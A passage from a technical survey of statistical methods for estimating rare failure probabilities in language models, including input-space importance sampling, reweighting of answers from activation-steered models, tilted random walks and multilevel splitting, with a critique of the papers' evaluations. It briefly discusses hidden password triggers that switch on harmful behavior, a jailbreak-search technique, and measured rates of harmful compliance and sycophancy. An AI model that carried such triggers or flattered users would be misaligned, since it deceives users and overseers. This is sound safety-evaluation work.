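The estimate is still unbiased. If someone repeated the experiment about $10^{14}$ times, one repetition would probably include an all-B input, with a weight of $10^{10}$. Its estimate of the probability would be ten million, an absurd value but just large enough to bring the average of all the repetitions up to the true value. The true relative standard error is about ten million, while the one calculated from the sample is 0.04.

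The Chatterjee–Diaconis formula implies that this proposal needs about $10^{17}$ draws, compared with about $10^7$ for plain sampling. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that explains why. For the estimate to converge to the right value, $w(x)/P$ must be small compared with the number of draws $n$ for a typical failure drawn from $q^*$. In ordinary use, 99.9% of failures are all-B inputs, for which this ratio is about $10^{17}$, compared with about 0.003 for an all-A input.

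*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens with a bell curve. The input is a standard normal number, which counts as a failure if it is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, and the proposal is the same curve centered on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.75$, the true probability is about $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$, but the estimate settles near $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, the probability of the upper tail alone. With 10,000 draws, the error calculated from the sample would be about 2%.

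Missing a group of failures does little harm if the group contributes little to the total probability of failure. If $k$ is 1.25 instead, the lower tail contributes less than 1% of the total, and nearly every run gives a good estimate even though the theoretical variance is enormous. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for reasons like this that a variance criterion can be too strict. The paper also concedes that, with a fixed number of draws, it can be hard to tell whether a group is safe to leave out.

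One common precaution is to draw some inputs from the original distribution $p$. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, points out that this caps the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10. The cap prevents absurd estimates of ten million, but the sample can still miss failures. Arief and colleagues address this with a mixture that has a component for every important group of failures.

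| Proposal in the ten-token example | Chance that 1,000 draws include an all-B input | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.9 | $10^{-14}$ | About 10 million |
| 90% of draws with A at 0.9, 10% from the original distribution | $10^{-5}$ | About 310 |
| Half of draws with A at 0.9, half with B at 0.9 | Practically certain | 0.07 |

The last proposal works well, but only a tester who already knew about the all-B failures would have chosen it.

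No calculation on the 1,000 draws in the ten-token example could show whether all-B inputs cause failures, because the draws and their weights are the same either way. Chatterjee and Diaconis criticize judging convergence by the sample variance and suggest looking at the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, but that share would also be the same in both cases.

### Reweighting each token position separately

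Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers for language models, and both need information about which inputs are likely to cause failures. In engineering and finance, milder failures can provide it. In *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, Deo and Murthy (2021) build a proposal distribution for very large losses from the pattern of moderately large ones. This works when losses grow in a regular way as the inputs become more extreme. Text has no comparable scale, so Wu and Hilton use the target token's logit, which shows how close the model came to producing the token.

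Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the token positions independent and changes the token probabilities at each one. It uses the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the input, where each position is represented as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, all zeros except for a 1 at the token that is present. This gradient approximates how the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. One backward pass gives this approximation for every token at every position.

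The method then works as follows:

1. Start with $q$ equal to the input distribution.
2. Draw inputs from $q$ and compute the gradient of the target's logit, $M_t$, on each.
3. Average the gradients to get a score $s_i(v)$ for each token $v$ at each position $i$.
4. Set the new probability of $v$ at position $i$ proportional to $p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}$, where $p_i(v)$ is its original probability and $T$ is a setting called the temperature.
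5. Return to step 2 with the new $q$. The scores depend on $q$ and $q$ depends on the scores, so the method has to refine them in turn.
6. Draw inputs from $q$, weight each failure by the product of $p_i/q_i$ over all positions, and average.

This temperature applies only to the search; the model picks its output deterministically throughout. In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center justifies the exponential formula by noting that, for a given score, it produces the distribution that maximizes the average score minus $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. A lower temperature therefore favors high scores over closeness to the original distribution.

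The ten-token example shows the effect. Suppose that the score of A is 2.2 at every position and all other tokens score 0.

| Temperature | Probability of A at each position | Chance of an all-A draw | Chance of an all-B draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 35% | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 99% | $6 \times 10^{-36}$ |

The lowest temperature is the best of the three if only all-A inputs cause failures, but it is the worst for finding any other kind of failure. Refining the scores can make this worse. Once most draws are nearly all A, the gradients reflect the model's behavior only around such inputs. Replacing a single A with a B there moves the input away from failure, so B gets a low score even though ten Bs would cause a failure.

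### Walking through whole inputs

Independent positions are a poor fit when a failure depends on a combination of tokens. The Alignment Research Center's example is a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton's second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the whole input by its actual logit:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}}{Z}.$$

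The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it would require running the model on every possible input, so sampling directly from this $q$ is infeasible. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead uses a random walk that changes one token at a time and, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to $q$.

Each step begins with an input $x$. The program picks a position at random and computes the gradient of the target's logit there. It then draws a replacement token, favoring those that the gradient predicts will raise the logit, which gives a candidate input $x'$. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for writing jailbreak prompts. Let $\phi(x'|x)$ be the probability of suggesting $x'$ from $x$. The walk moves to $x'$ with probability

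$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x|x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'|x)}\right)$$

and otherwise stays where it is. $Z$ appears in both $q(x')$ and $q(x)$, so it cancels.

If the program were equally likely to suggest a change and its reverse, the walk would always accept a move to an input with a higher $q$ and would sometimes accept a move to a lower one. For example, at a temperature of 1, a replacement that is as common as the original token but lowers the logit by 1 would be accepted 37% of the time. In practice, the gradient makes some suggestions more likely than their reverse, and the two $\phi$ terms correct for this. Once the walk has settled, the correction makes moves from $x$ to $x'$ exactly as frequent as moves back, so the walk visits each input in proportion to its $q$.

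The walk starts from an input that may be very unlike a typical draw from $q$, so the program discards an initial stretch of inputs, called the burn-in. Consecutive inputs in the walk differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent draws.

The weights $p(x)/q(x) = Z\,e^{-M_t(x)/T}$ include the constant $Z$, which cancelled in the acceptance step. One option is to estimate $Z$ by plain sampling, since it is the average of $e^{M_t(x)/T}$ over ordinary inputs. The other is to avoid $Z$ by dividing the sum of $e^{-M_t(x)/T}$ over the failing inputs in the walk by its sum over all the inputs in the walk. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that this kind of ratio needs about the same number of draws as the standard estimate. However, their result assumes independent draws and measures absolute error, which can be small even when the estimate of a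 very small probability is off by a large factor.

### An example where only the walk works

Suppose an input has ten random hexadecimal characters arranged in five pairs. Each matching pair adds 5 to the target's logit, and the model outputs the target only when all five pairs match, which happens with probability $(1/16)^5$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

ITGIS does no better than plain sampling here. Every character has the same one-in-sixteen chance of matching its partner, so all characters get the same score on average. The proposal therefore stays equal to the original distribution, and 65,536 draws have only a 6% chance of including a failure. At a temperature of 1, MHIS makes each pair match about 91% of the time once its random walk has converged, and all five pairs match in about 62% of its inputs.

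To move from one matching pair to another, such as from "aa" to "bb", the walk first has to break the match, which lowers $q$ by a factor of about 148. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the factor to about 12, but then only about 2% of inputs have five matches. If the failures form groups separated by larger gaps, the walk can stay in one group for the whole run and miss the others, as the proposal that favored A did.

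The constant $Z$ is also hard to estimate. About 62% of it comes from inputs with five matches, which plain sampling usually misses, so the first option would usually make the final probability too low by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the ratio's denominator comes from inputs with no matches, and a walk of 65,536 inputs would probably include none of them. The ratio would then make the final probability too high by a factor of about 3.6. If a tester computes both and the results are very different, at least one of them is wrong.

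### The test on small language models

Wu and Hilton tried both methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They used their eight distributions of independent tokens, each of which produces inputs of a fixed length. These include the hexadecimal strings, the screamed capitals, a string of random English words, and a jumble of Python tokens that ends in a colon.

For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Three models and eight distributions give 6,144 combinations of model, distribution and token. Each method had a budget of about $2^{16}$ runs, roughly 1/65,536 of the number used to compute the reference probabilities.

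This design can expose a missed group of failures. If a sampler finds only inputs that account for a small part of a token's probability, its estimate will fall well below the reference probability. The samples alone would not show that failures were missed, and a tester working on a real catastrophic behavior would have no reference probability to compare with.

The Alignment Research Center found that ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. It suggests this is because larger models are less like linear functions of their input and are more likely to respond to interactions between tokens. ITGIS assumes that the contributions of separate tokens roughly add up. When that is nearly true, ITGIS has the advantage because it draws independent inputs with exactly known weights, while MHIS uses part of its compute on burn-in and on inputs that resemble one another. When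 combinations of tokens matter, as in the example of the five pairs, the MHIS walk can follow combinations that ITGIS cannot.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because models with more layers differ in other ways too. Three sizes are also weak evidence of a trend, and the largest model had only four layers, so the advantage of MHIS may not continue in models with dozens. Performance also varied considerably across the eight distributions. On average, both methods did better than Wu and Hilton's activation-based methods.

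### Where the search breaks down

Both methods need the probability of each input under the original distribution. This is easy to compute when tokens are independent, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a real user types a particular message. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a second language model to generate the inputs, since the product of its token probabilities gives $p(x)$. ITGIS as defined would not apply to these inputs, because it needs token positions to be independent. MHIS could work in principle, but changing an early token would change the probabilities of all later tokens, so each step would take more computation.

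The output is also limited to one token chosen deterministically. The search can therefore score inputs by the target token's logit, which rises smoothly as the model gets closer to producing that token. A behavior such as "deletes the user's files" has no single logit, and a search guided by a poor substitute could easily miss most of the failures.

The most serious limitation is that the method has to find failing inputs. This makes importance sampling at least as hard as red-teaming, which is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. If the search finds nothing, the method returns an estimate of zero.

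The Alignment Research Center gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function designed so that no feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen output. But anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output, about $2^{-256}$, by treating the function as random. A hidden trigger in a language model, such as a password that switches on harmful behavior, could be similarly hard to find if no gradient pointed toward it. The center acknowledges that more sophisticated samplers might find failures that these two methods miss, but it didn't test them because it was more interested in methods that don't need to find a failure.

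### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Importance sampling can give a lower bound on a probability far below $1/n$. The simplest bound is the sum of $p(x)$ over the distinct failing inputs found, which has no statistical uncertainty. This bound is usually too small to be useful for long inputs, because each one is very improbable. For example, a particular string of 30 random hexadecimal characters has a probability of only about $10^{-36}$.

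A statistical lower bound is more practical. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the estimate is $10^{-6}$, the tester can say with 95% confidence that $P$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-8}$. This bound holds even if the proposal has missed whole groups of failures. It is valid for ITGIS as long as the final draws come from a fixed proposal, but only approximate for MHIS because of the burn-in and the estimated constant.

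An upper bound is much harder. Suppose that $n$ draws from the proposal include no failures. By the rule of three, the probability of a failure under $q$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If $W$ is the largest weight that any failing input could have, then

$$P \le \frac{3W}{n}.$$

To improve on plain sampling, $W$ has to be below 1, so the proposal must make every possible failing input more likely than it was originally. But the probabilities under $q$ sum to one, so other inputs must become less likely, and the tester would need a separate argument that none of those inputs fail. Mixing in the original distribution doesn't help. If a tenth of the draws come from $p$, $W$ can be as high as 10, and the bound can be ten times weaker than the one from plain sampling.

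Arief and colleagues can supply such an argument for some physical systems, like a self-driving car in a simulator. They assume that any situation more extreme than a failing one also fails, which lets them train a classifier that never labels a failing situation as safe. The region it marks as dangerous contains every failure, so the region's probability is at least $P$, and they estimate that probability by importance sampling. Text has no natural order that would justify the same assumption, since adding an alarming word to a prompt can turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

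## Sampling outputs from an altered model and reweighting them

Wu and Hilton's samplers search for inputs that cause failures, so they require the probability of each input. This problem disappears when the query is fixed and only the answer is random, because the model gives the probability of every answer. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Angell and colleagues use these probabilities to estimate how likely a harmful answer is for each query. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight the harmful ones. A judge reads each complete answer, so the target behavior no longer has to be a single token.

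### The estimator

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to query $c$, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the same probability for the altered model. The judge's verdict $h(x; c)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. With $k$ answers drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c).$$

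This is ordinary importance sampling with answers in place of inputs. Each weight is a product over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose the original model opens its answer compliantly once in 1,000 runs and refuses otherwise, while the altered model opens compliantly half the time. After a compliant opening, the two models behave identically, and 80% of the answers are harmful. About 400 of 1,000 answers from the altered model will be harmful, each with a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is $400 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 8 \times 10^{-4}$, with a relative standard error of about 4%. Plain sampling would need about 830,000 answers to reach the same relative standard error.

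The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The estimate is therefore unbiased unless the decoding settings exclude unlikely tokens.

### Why long answers make the weights unstable

The example is favorable because the two models differ at a single point. A real alteration usually shifts the probability of nearly every token a little, and Yang and colleagues point out that these small differences multiply over a long answer.

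A second invented example shows how fast this happens. An alteration raises the probability of a harmful answer from $10^{-4}$ to one half, but it also changes a harmless choice between two synonyms at every token. The original model picks each synonym half the time, while the altered model picks the first one 60% of the time. Each use of the first synonym multiplies the weight by $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$, and each use of the second multiplies it by $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. These factors average 1, but their squares average 1.0417. If $c$ is again the standard deviation of the weights among harmful answers divided by their mean, then $1 + c^2 = 1.0417^T$ for answers of $T$ tokens.

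| Tokens written by the altered model | $1 + c^2$ | Answers needed for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 59 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 208,000 | 42 million |

Plain sampling needs about a million answers to estimate a probability of $10^{-4}$ with the same precision. For 300-token answers, importance sampling with this altered model therefore needs about 40 times as many answers as sampling from the original.

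Most estimates also come out too low, because most samples contain too few of the rare answers with very large weights. These answers raise the average so much that a typical harmful answer of 300 tokens has about 1/420 of the average weight.

### Strength, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues alter the model by shifting its activations while it generates an answer. Three settings determine how far the altered model departs from the original.

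The strength setting scales the size of the shift. If the shift is too weak, harmful answers stay rare. If it is too strong, the altered model produces many harmful answers, but many may be ones the original model would hardly ever write, and the weights become very uneven.

The mixing setting, $\alpha$, blends the next-token probabilities of the two models at every step:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,p.$$

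In the synonym example, an equal blend lowers the altered model's probability of choosing the first synonym from 60% to 55%, which reduces $1+c^2$ over 300 tokens from 208,000 to about 20. The blend also weakens the push toward harmful answers, so fewer samples will be failures.

Mixing the two models token by token limits each token's ratio $p/q_{\text{mix}}$ to at most $1/\alpha$, which is 2 for an equal blend, but the weight of a 300-token answer could still be as high as $2^{300}$. A tester could get a much tighter limit by choosing one model at random, with equal probability, to write the whole answer. The answer's weight could then never exceed 2, as with the mixtures that Hesterberg recommends.

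The switching setting is the number of tokens after which the original model takes over. The original model generates every later token, so the later ratios are all 1 and the weight stops changing. In the table above, switching after ten tokens would keep the number of answers needed at about 200, whatever their length, provided that half of them were still harmful. That proportion is plausible when the opening words determine whether the model complies. Switching would work poorly if the original model often went back to refusing after it took over, or if the harmful part usually came late in an answer that started innocently.

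### Choosing the settings

The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to harmful answers, $q^*$. Angell and colleagues look for the settings that bring the altered model closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q^*\,\|\,q)$. This is the divergence that determines the number of draws in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result. Nobody can sample from $q^*$ directly, so they use the cross-entropy method, an established technique from rare-event simulation:

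1. Make a grid of possible settings, each a combination $\phi$ of strength, mixing and switching.
2. Generate answers to a tenth of the queries, choosing the settings at random for each answer, and have the judge read them.
3. Give each harmful answer its importance weight $w_i$, so that answers the original model is likelier to write count for more.
4. For every $\phi$ in the grid, compute the score below, and keep the $\phi$ with the lowest.

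$$\hat{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h(x_i; c)\, \log q_\phi(x_i \mid c)$$

A low score means the settings make the harmful answers in the sample likely. Scoring a new $\phi$ takes one pass through the model per answer and no new sampling, so it is practical to try a large grid of values.

The search is guided only by harmful answers it has already sampled, so if none of the randomly chosen settings produces a certain kind of failure, that kind doesn't affect the result. The weights in the score can also be as unstable as those in the final estimate.

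All the queries share one choice of settings, which creates another problem if the score is added up over queries as printed. Each query then counts in proportion to its failure probability, so a query that fails once in a hundred answers would have 10,000 times the influence of one that fails once in a million. The chosen settings would suit the queries that fail often, although the method is most needed for those that fail rarely.

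### The test on five models

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests for which they had already drawn 10,000 plain answers per request. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the altered model and compared the resulting estimates with those from plain sampling, and most pairs were close. They report that the method matches the plain-sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, 500 plain answers would have only a 5% chance of including a failure.

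The result is impressive for failures that occur in, say, one answer in a hundred, because the reference contains about 100 of them. The evidence is much weaker at a failure rate of $10^{-4}$, where the reference contains one failure on average. Its relative standard error is then about 100%, so an estimator could be off by a factor of two or three without the comparison showing it. The figure of 10 to 20 is just 10,000 divided by 1,000 and by 500. It is not a comparison at equal accuracy, because plain sampling might need more or fewer than 10,000 samples to be as accurate as the reweighted estimate.

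The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples, which removes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Those requests could have exposed overestimates, because an estimate of $10^{-2}$ would be clearly wrong if none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. Leaving them out also inflates the remaining reference probabilities for the rarest failures. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has a 9.5% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, its reference probability is at least $10^{-4}$, so even a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

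They also raise every estimate below $10^{-6}$, including zeros, to $10^{-6}$, which allows zeros to be plotted on a logarithmic scale. If they used the same floor when averaging the errors, the measured advantage over plain sampling depends partly on the floor, since plain sampling returns zero more often.

A separate test with 500 samples per request supports the settings from the cross-entropy search. They had a lower mean squared error than any other strength tried, on all the models. However, this measure depends almost entirely on common failures. Estimating 0.12 for a probability of 0.1 adds 40,000 times as much squared error as estimating zero for a probability of $10^{-4}$.

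Liu and colleagues later retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with about 1,000 samples. For three kinds of harmful request, its average estimate was off by 31% to 129%.

### Flattery and invented facts

Angell and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary questions, testing Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 questions for each behavior, all worded to invite it. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that does not exist.

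The judge, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the behavior and one for coherence. An answer counted as a failure only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence score matters because a strong alteration can make a model produce gibberish, which a judge might otherwise score as a made-up fact.

Reweighting was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer behavior on these questions. This shows that the method is not limited to harmful requests. But the sample was only 20 questions, all chosen because the behavior was common enough for plain sampling to provide a reference. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a sycophantic or invented answer to a typical harmless question is negligible, and they leave estimating such cases to future work.

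### Estimates far below the reference

Some of the printed estimates are extremely small, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4 and about $10^{-7}$ for two requests to Llama-3.1-8B. As Yang and colleagues note, the smallest nonzero reference in the experiment is $10^{-4}$, so none of these estimates has been checked.

An estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ from 500 or 1,000 answers means that the weights of all the harmful answers added up to a few billionths. The altered model did misbehave, but in ways that the original model almost never would. The sample looks much the same whether the original hardly ever misbehaves on this request or has its own, more natural way of misbehaving that the altered model seldom or never produced.

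Dividing the sample's unbiased estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ by 20, as with searches over inputs, gives a lower bound on the probability of $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ with 95% confidence. If the 10,000 plain answers included no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The upper bound is about a billion times the lower one, and the estimate does not reduce it.

The samples can also become less useful if the developer's definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues point out that an altered model built for one definition may rarely produce answers that only a wider definition covers. The reweighted estimate would still be unbiased in principle, since the altered model can produce any answer, but the samples could easily miss most of the newly included failures.

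### Altering the model without examples of failure

The cross-entropy search has to learn from harmful answers, but for very rare behaviors there may be none. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model on a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the behavior becomes more likely. If the behavior is that a certain token appears somewhere in the answer, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability across positions. A penalty keeps the altered model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's, and the program strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

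For target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, Yang and colleagues report that the method is on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. Scoring each answer under both models made sampling only 10% to 14% slower. The tests used small models (up to about 2.6 billion parameters) and answers of at most 50 tokens. They also targeted single tokens, for which the surrogate is unusually good. If the surrogate gives low scores to one kind of failure, the altered model may never produce it. Yang and colleagues stress that the sample may miss an important kind of failure even when the weights are in a healthy range.

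### Sampling whole answers from tilted distributions

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) leaves the model unchanged and uses a random walk to collect unusual answers. The walk resembles Wu and Hilton's Metropolis–Hastings sampler, but it moves through answers to a fixed prompt instead of through inputs.

The method needs a numerical score $\phi(x)$ for every answer, such as its reading difficulty. It then defines a family of tilted distributions:

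$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

The constant $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model. A negative $\lambda$ shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, and a positive $\lambda$ shifts it toward low-scoring ones. With $\lambda = -1$, the probability of an answer that scores 14, relative to one that scores 4, increases by a factor of about 22,000.

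The walk for a given $\lambda$ works as follows:

1. Start with an answer from the original model.
2. Pick a random position, keep the text before it, and have the original model write the rest again.
3. Compute the new answer's score $\phi'$ and accept the answer with probability $\min\left(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi' - \phi)}\right)$. If it is rejected, keep the old answer.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then increase the tilt slightly and continue from the current answer.

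The acceptance rule does not contain the model's token probabilities. They cancel because the original model writes each new ending.

A walk shows which answers are common under its own tilted distribution, but its constant $Z(\lambda)$ is unknown. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a technique from computational chemistry, recovers the constants by comparing walks. Neighboring tilts produce some answers with the same scores, and all the walks have to agree about how common those scores are under the original model. This gives a set of equations for the constants. Each answer in the pooled sample then gets the weight

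$$w(x) = \left(\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, \frac{e^{-\lambda_j \phi(x)}}{Z(\lambda_j)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of answers that came from tilt $\lambda_j$. The estimated probability of a range of scores is the average over the pool of $w(x)$ for answers in that range and zero for the others. Neighboring distributions must overlap for this to work, and Dorman and colleagues require a measured overlap of at least 0.03.

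### The experiments on TinyStories

Dorman and colleagues used a TinyStories model with eight million parameters, trained to write simple children's stories. The model continued one opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. They measured two scores. One was the log-probability of the continuation. The other was the automated readability index, which equals

$$4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43.$$

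An index of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six and an index of 14 to a university student, so a very high value counts as a failure for a model meant to write for children.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues compared 4.2 million plain continuations with about eight million steps of the random walk. Each method used roughly 400 million tokens, because a step rewrites only half the text on average. The smallest nonzero probability that 4.2 million plain samples can estimate is about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. They describe the densities reached by the walks as orders of magnitude below what plain sampling could reach, but do not give the smallest value. With four other openings, the walks again reached further into nearly every tail than plain sampling did.

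Their error analysis is more thorough than most in this field:

- They discard the first 10% of each walk's steps as burn-in.
- They run several walks at each tilt and compare the variation between walks with the variation within them, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic. A value near 1 suggests that the walks have reached the same distribution, and they drop any tilt with a value of 1.1 or more.
- They make 100 new data sets by drawing whole walks at random with replacement, repeat the entire calculation on each, and take the middle of the results as a 96% interval.
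- They repeat the estimate with only the first half of each walk to see how much it changes.

The intervals in the tails were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from plain sampling. But some estimates in the far tails changed by nearly 100% when the walks were doubled in length, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The changes were about half the width of the intervals or slightly less, so the intervals understate the total error. None of the checks can detect a kind of answer that every walk missed.

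Many of the least readable answers repeated a syllable dozens of times inside a name. The model gave this text a fairly high probability, although nothing like it appears in children's stories. A developer could easily block such answers by limiting repeated tokens.

### Where the walk gets stuck

The walk depends on a score that changes gradually. If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, all harmless answers score the same, however close they are to failing, so the walk can reach a failure only by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a substitute score in such cases, such as the number of words in an answer that hint at unsafe content.

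The beginning of an answer is especially hard to change. In a 100-token answer, only about one step in twenty rewrites the fifth token. Such a step also discards almost all of the text that produced the current score, so it is usually rejected. If a model decides whether to refuse in its first few words, a walk that starts from a refusal may take a very long time to reach a compliant answer. Walks with a strong tilt also got stuck in repetitive text. Possible remedies are using models that can rewrite the middle of a text and running walks at different tilts in parallel so that they can exchange answers.

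Yang and colleagues tested the method on the appearance of chosen tokens, guiding the walk with the same surrogate that their own method uses. The method found no occurrences of tokens with verified probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. This result needs independent confirmation because the method competes with their own, but it fits the weaknesses that Dorman and colleagues describe.

### Access, cost and the behaviors tested

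| | Angell and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Token probabilities and the ability to alter activations | The ability to continue a partial answer, plus token probabilities if the score uses them |
| Answers per query | 500 to 1,000, plus those used to choose the settings | About eight million for each score |
| Models | Five instruction-following models, most with seven billion parameters or more | One story model with eight million parameters |
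| Behavior | A judge's yes-or-no verdict on harm, sycophancy or hallucination | A numerical score for readability or log-probability |
| Smallest nonzero plain-sampling estimate | $10^{-4}$ | About $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The random walk needs less access, so an outside tester could in principle run it on a commercial model that accepts partial answers, but it needs far more sampling. If an answer to a harmful request averages 300 tokens, 1,000 answers take 300,000 tokens. The walks used more than a thousand times as many for one score on one prompt, but they gave the whole distribution of that score. Dorman and colleagues argue that this much sampling is modest for a large developer, since Google reported processing over a quadrillion tokens a month, but a safety test would need to cover many prompts.

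### Reasoning models and conversations

Neither group tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but Angell and colleagues show that their formula still applies to such models. For reasoning $r$ and final answer $a$, the weight is $p(r, a \mid c)/q(r, a \mid c)$, even if the judge reads only $a$. The weight has to include the reasoning because there is no practical way to sum the probabilities of all the chains that could lead to the same answer.

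These methods are harder to use on long outputs. In the synonym example, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would raise $1+c^2$ to about $10^{88}$. Switching back to the original model early would keep the weights manageable, but then a change to the first few sentences of reasoning would have to affect an answer thousands of tokens later. For the random walk, a longer text makes the early tokens even harder to change.

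Conversations also need a model of the user, because each message depends on the answers before it. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user and multiply the weights of all the model's turns:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t \mid c_{1:t}, x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid c_{1:t}, x_{<t})}.$$

Here $c_{1:t}$ are the user's messages up to turn $t$ and $x_{<t}$ are the model's earlier answers. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because the same simulator replies to both versions of the model. The estimate still applies only to conversations with that simulator. If real users press harder after a refusal than the simulated one does, the true failure rate could be much higher, and drawing more samples from the altered model would not reveal it.

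## Splitting a rare failure into likelier stages

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution, which is hard to find for long answers. Splitting can work without one. The tester defines a series of stages leading from ordinary behavior to failure, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their conditional probabilities to estimate the probability of failure.

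### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Suppose a score $s(x)$ measures how close the model comes to failing on input $x$, and a failure is any input that scores at least $L_K$. The tester picks lower thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ on the way. An input that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

$$P = \Pr[s(x)\ge L_1]\;\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s(x)\ge L_k \mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}].$$

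A probability of $10^{-6}$, for example, could be the product of six stage probabilities of 0.1 each. With 1,000 samples per stage, usually called particles, the fraction that passes has a relative variance of $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. If the stages are independent, the relative variance of the product is $1.009^6 - 1$, or about 0.055, which gives a relative standard error of about 23%. This estimate takes 6,000 runs of the model, while plain sampling would need about 18 million for the same error.

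The size of the stages matters little. Twenty stages, each with a probability of one half and 300 particles, also take 6,000 runs and give an error of about 26%. The advantage over plain sampling grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of $10^{-12}$, twelve stages with 12,000 runs in total give an error of about 34%. Plain sampling would need about nine trillion runs to match that.

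These figures are for an ideal case in which the tester can draw 1,000 new, independent inputs from all those that pass the previous threshold. In practice, a program has to generate the new inputs from the few sampled inputs that passed.

### Letting the samples set the thresholds

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a version called adaptive multilevel splitting, which chooses the thresholds as it runs. One of their targets was an image classifier that might mislabel a slightly altered picture. The score was the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the right one, so a score of zero or more meant a failure. The algorithm has six steps:

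1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of inputs at or above the threshold.
4. Discard the inputs below the threshold and copy the others at random until there are $N$ again.
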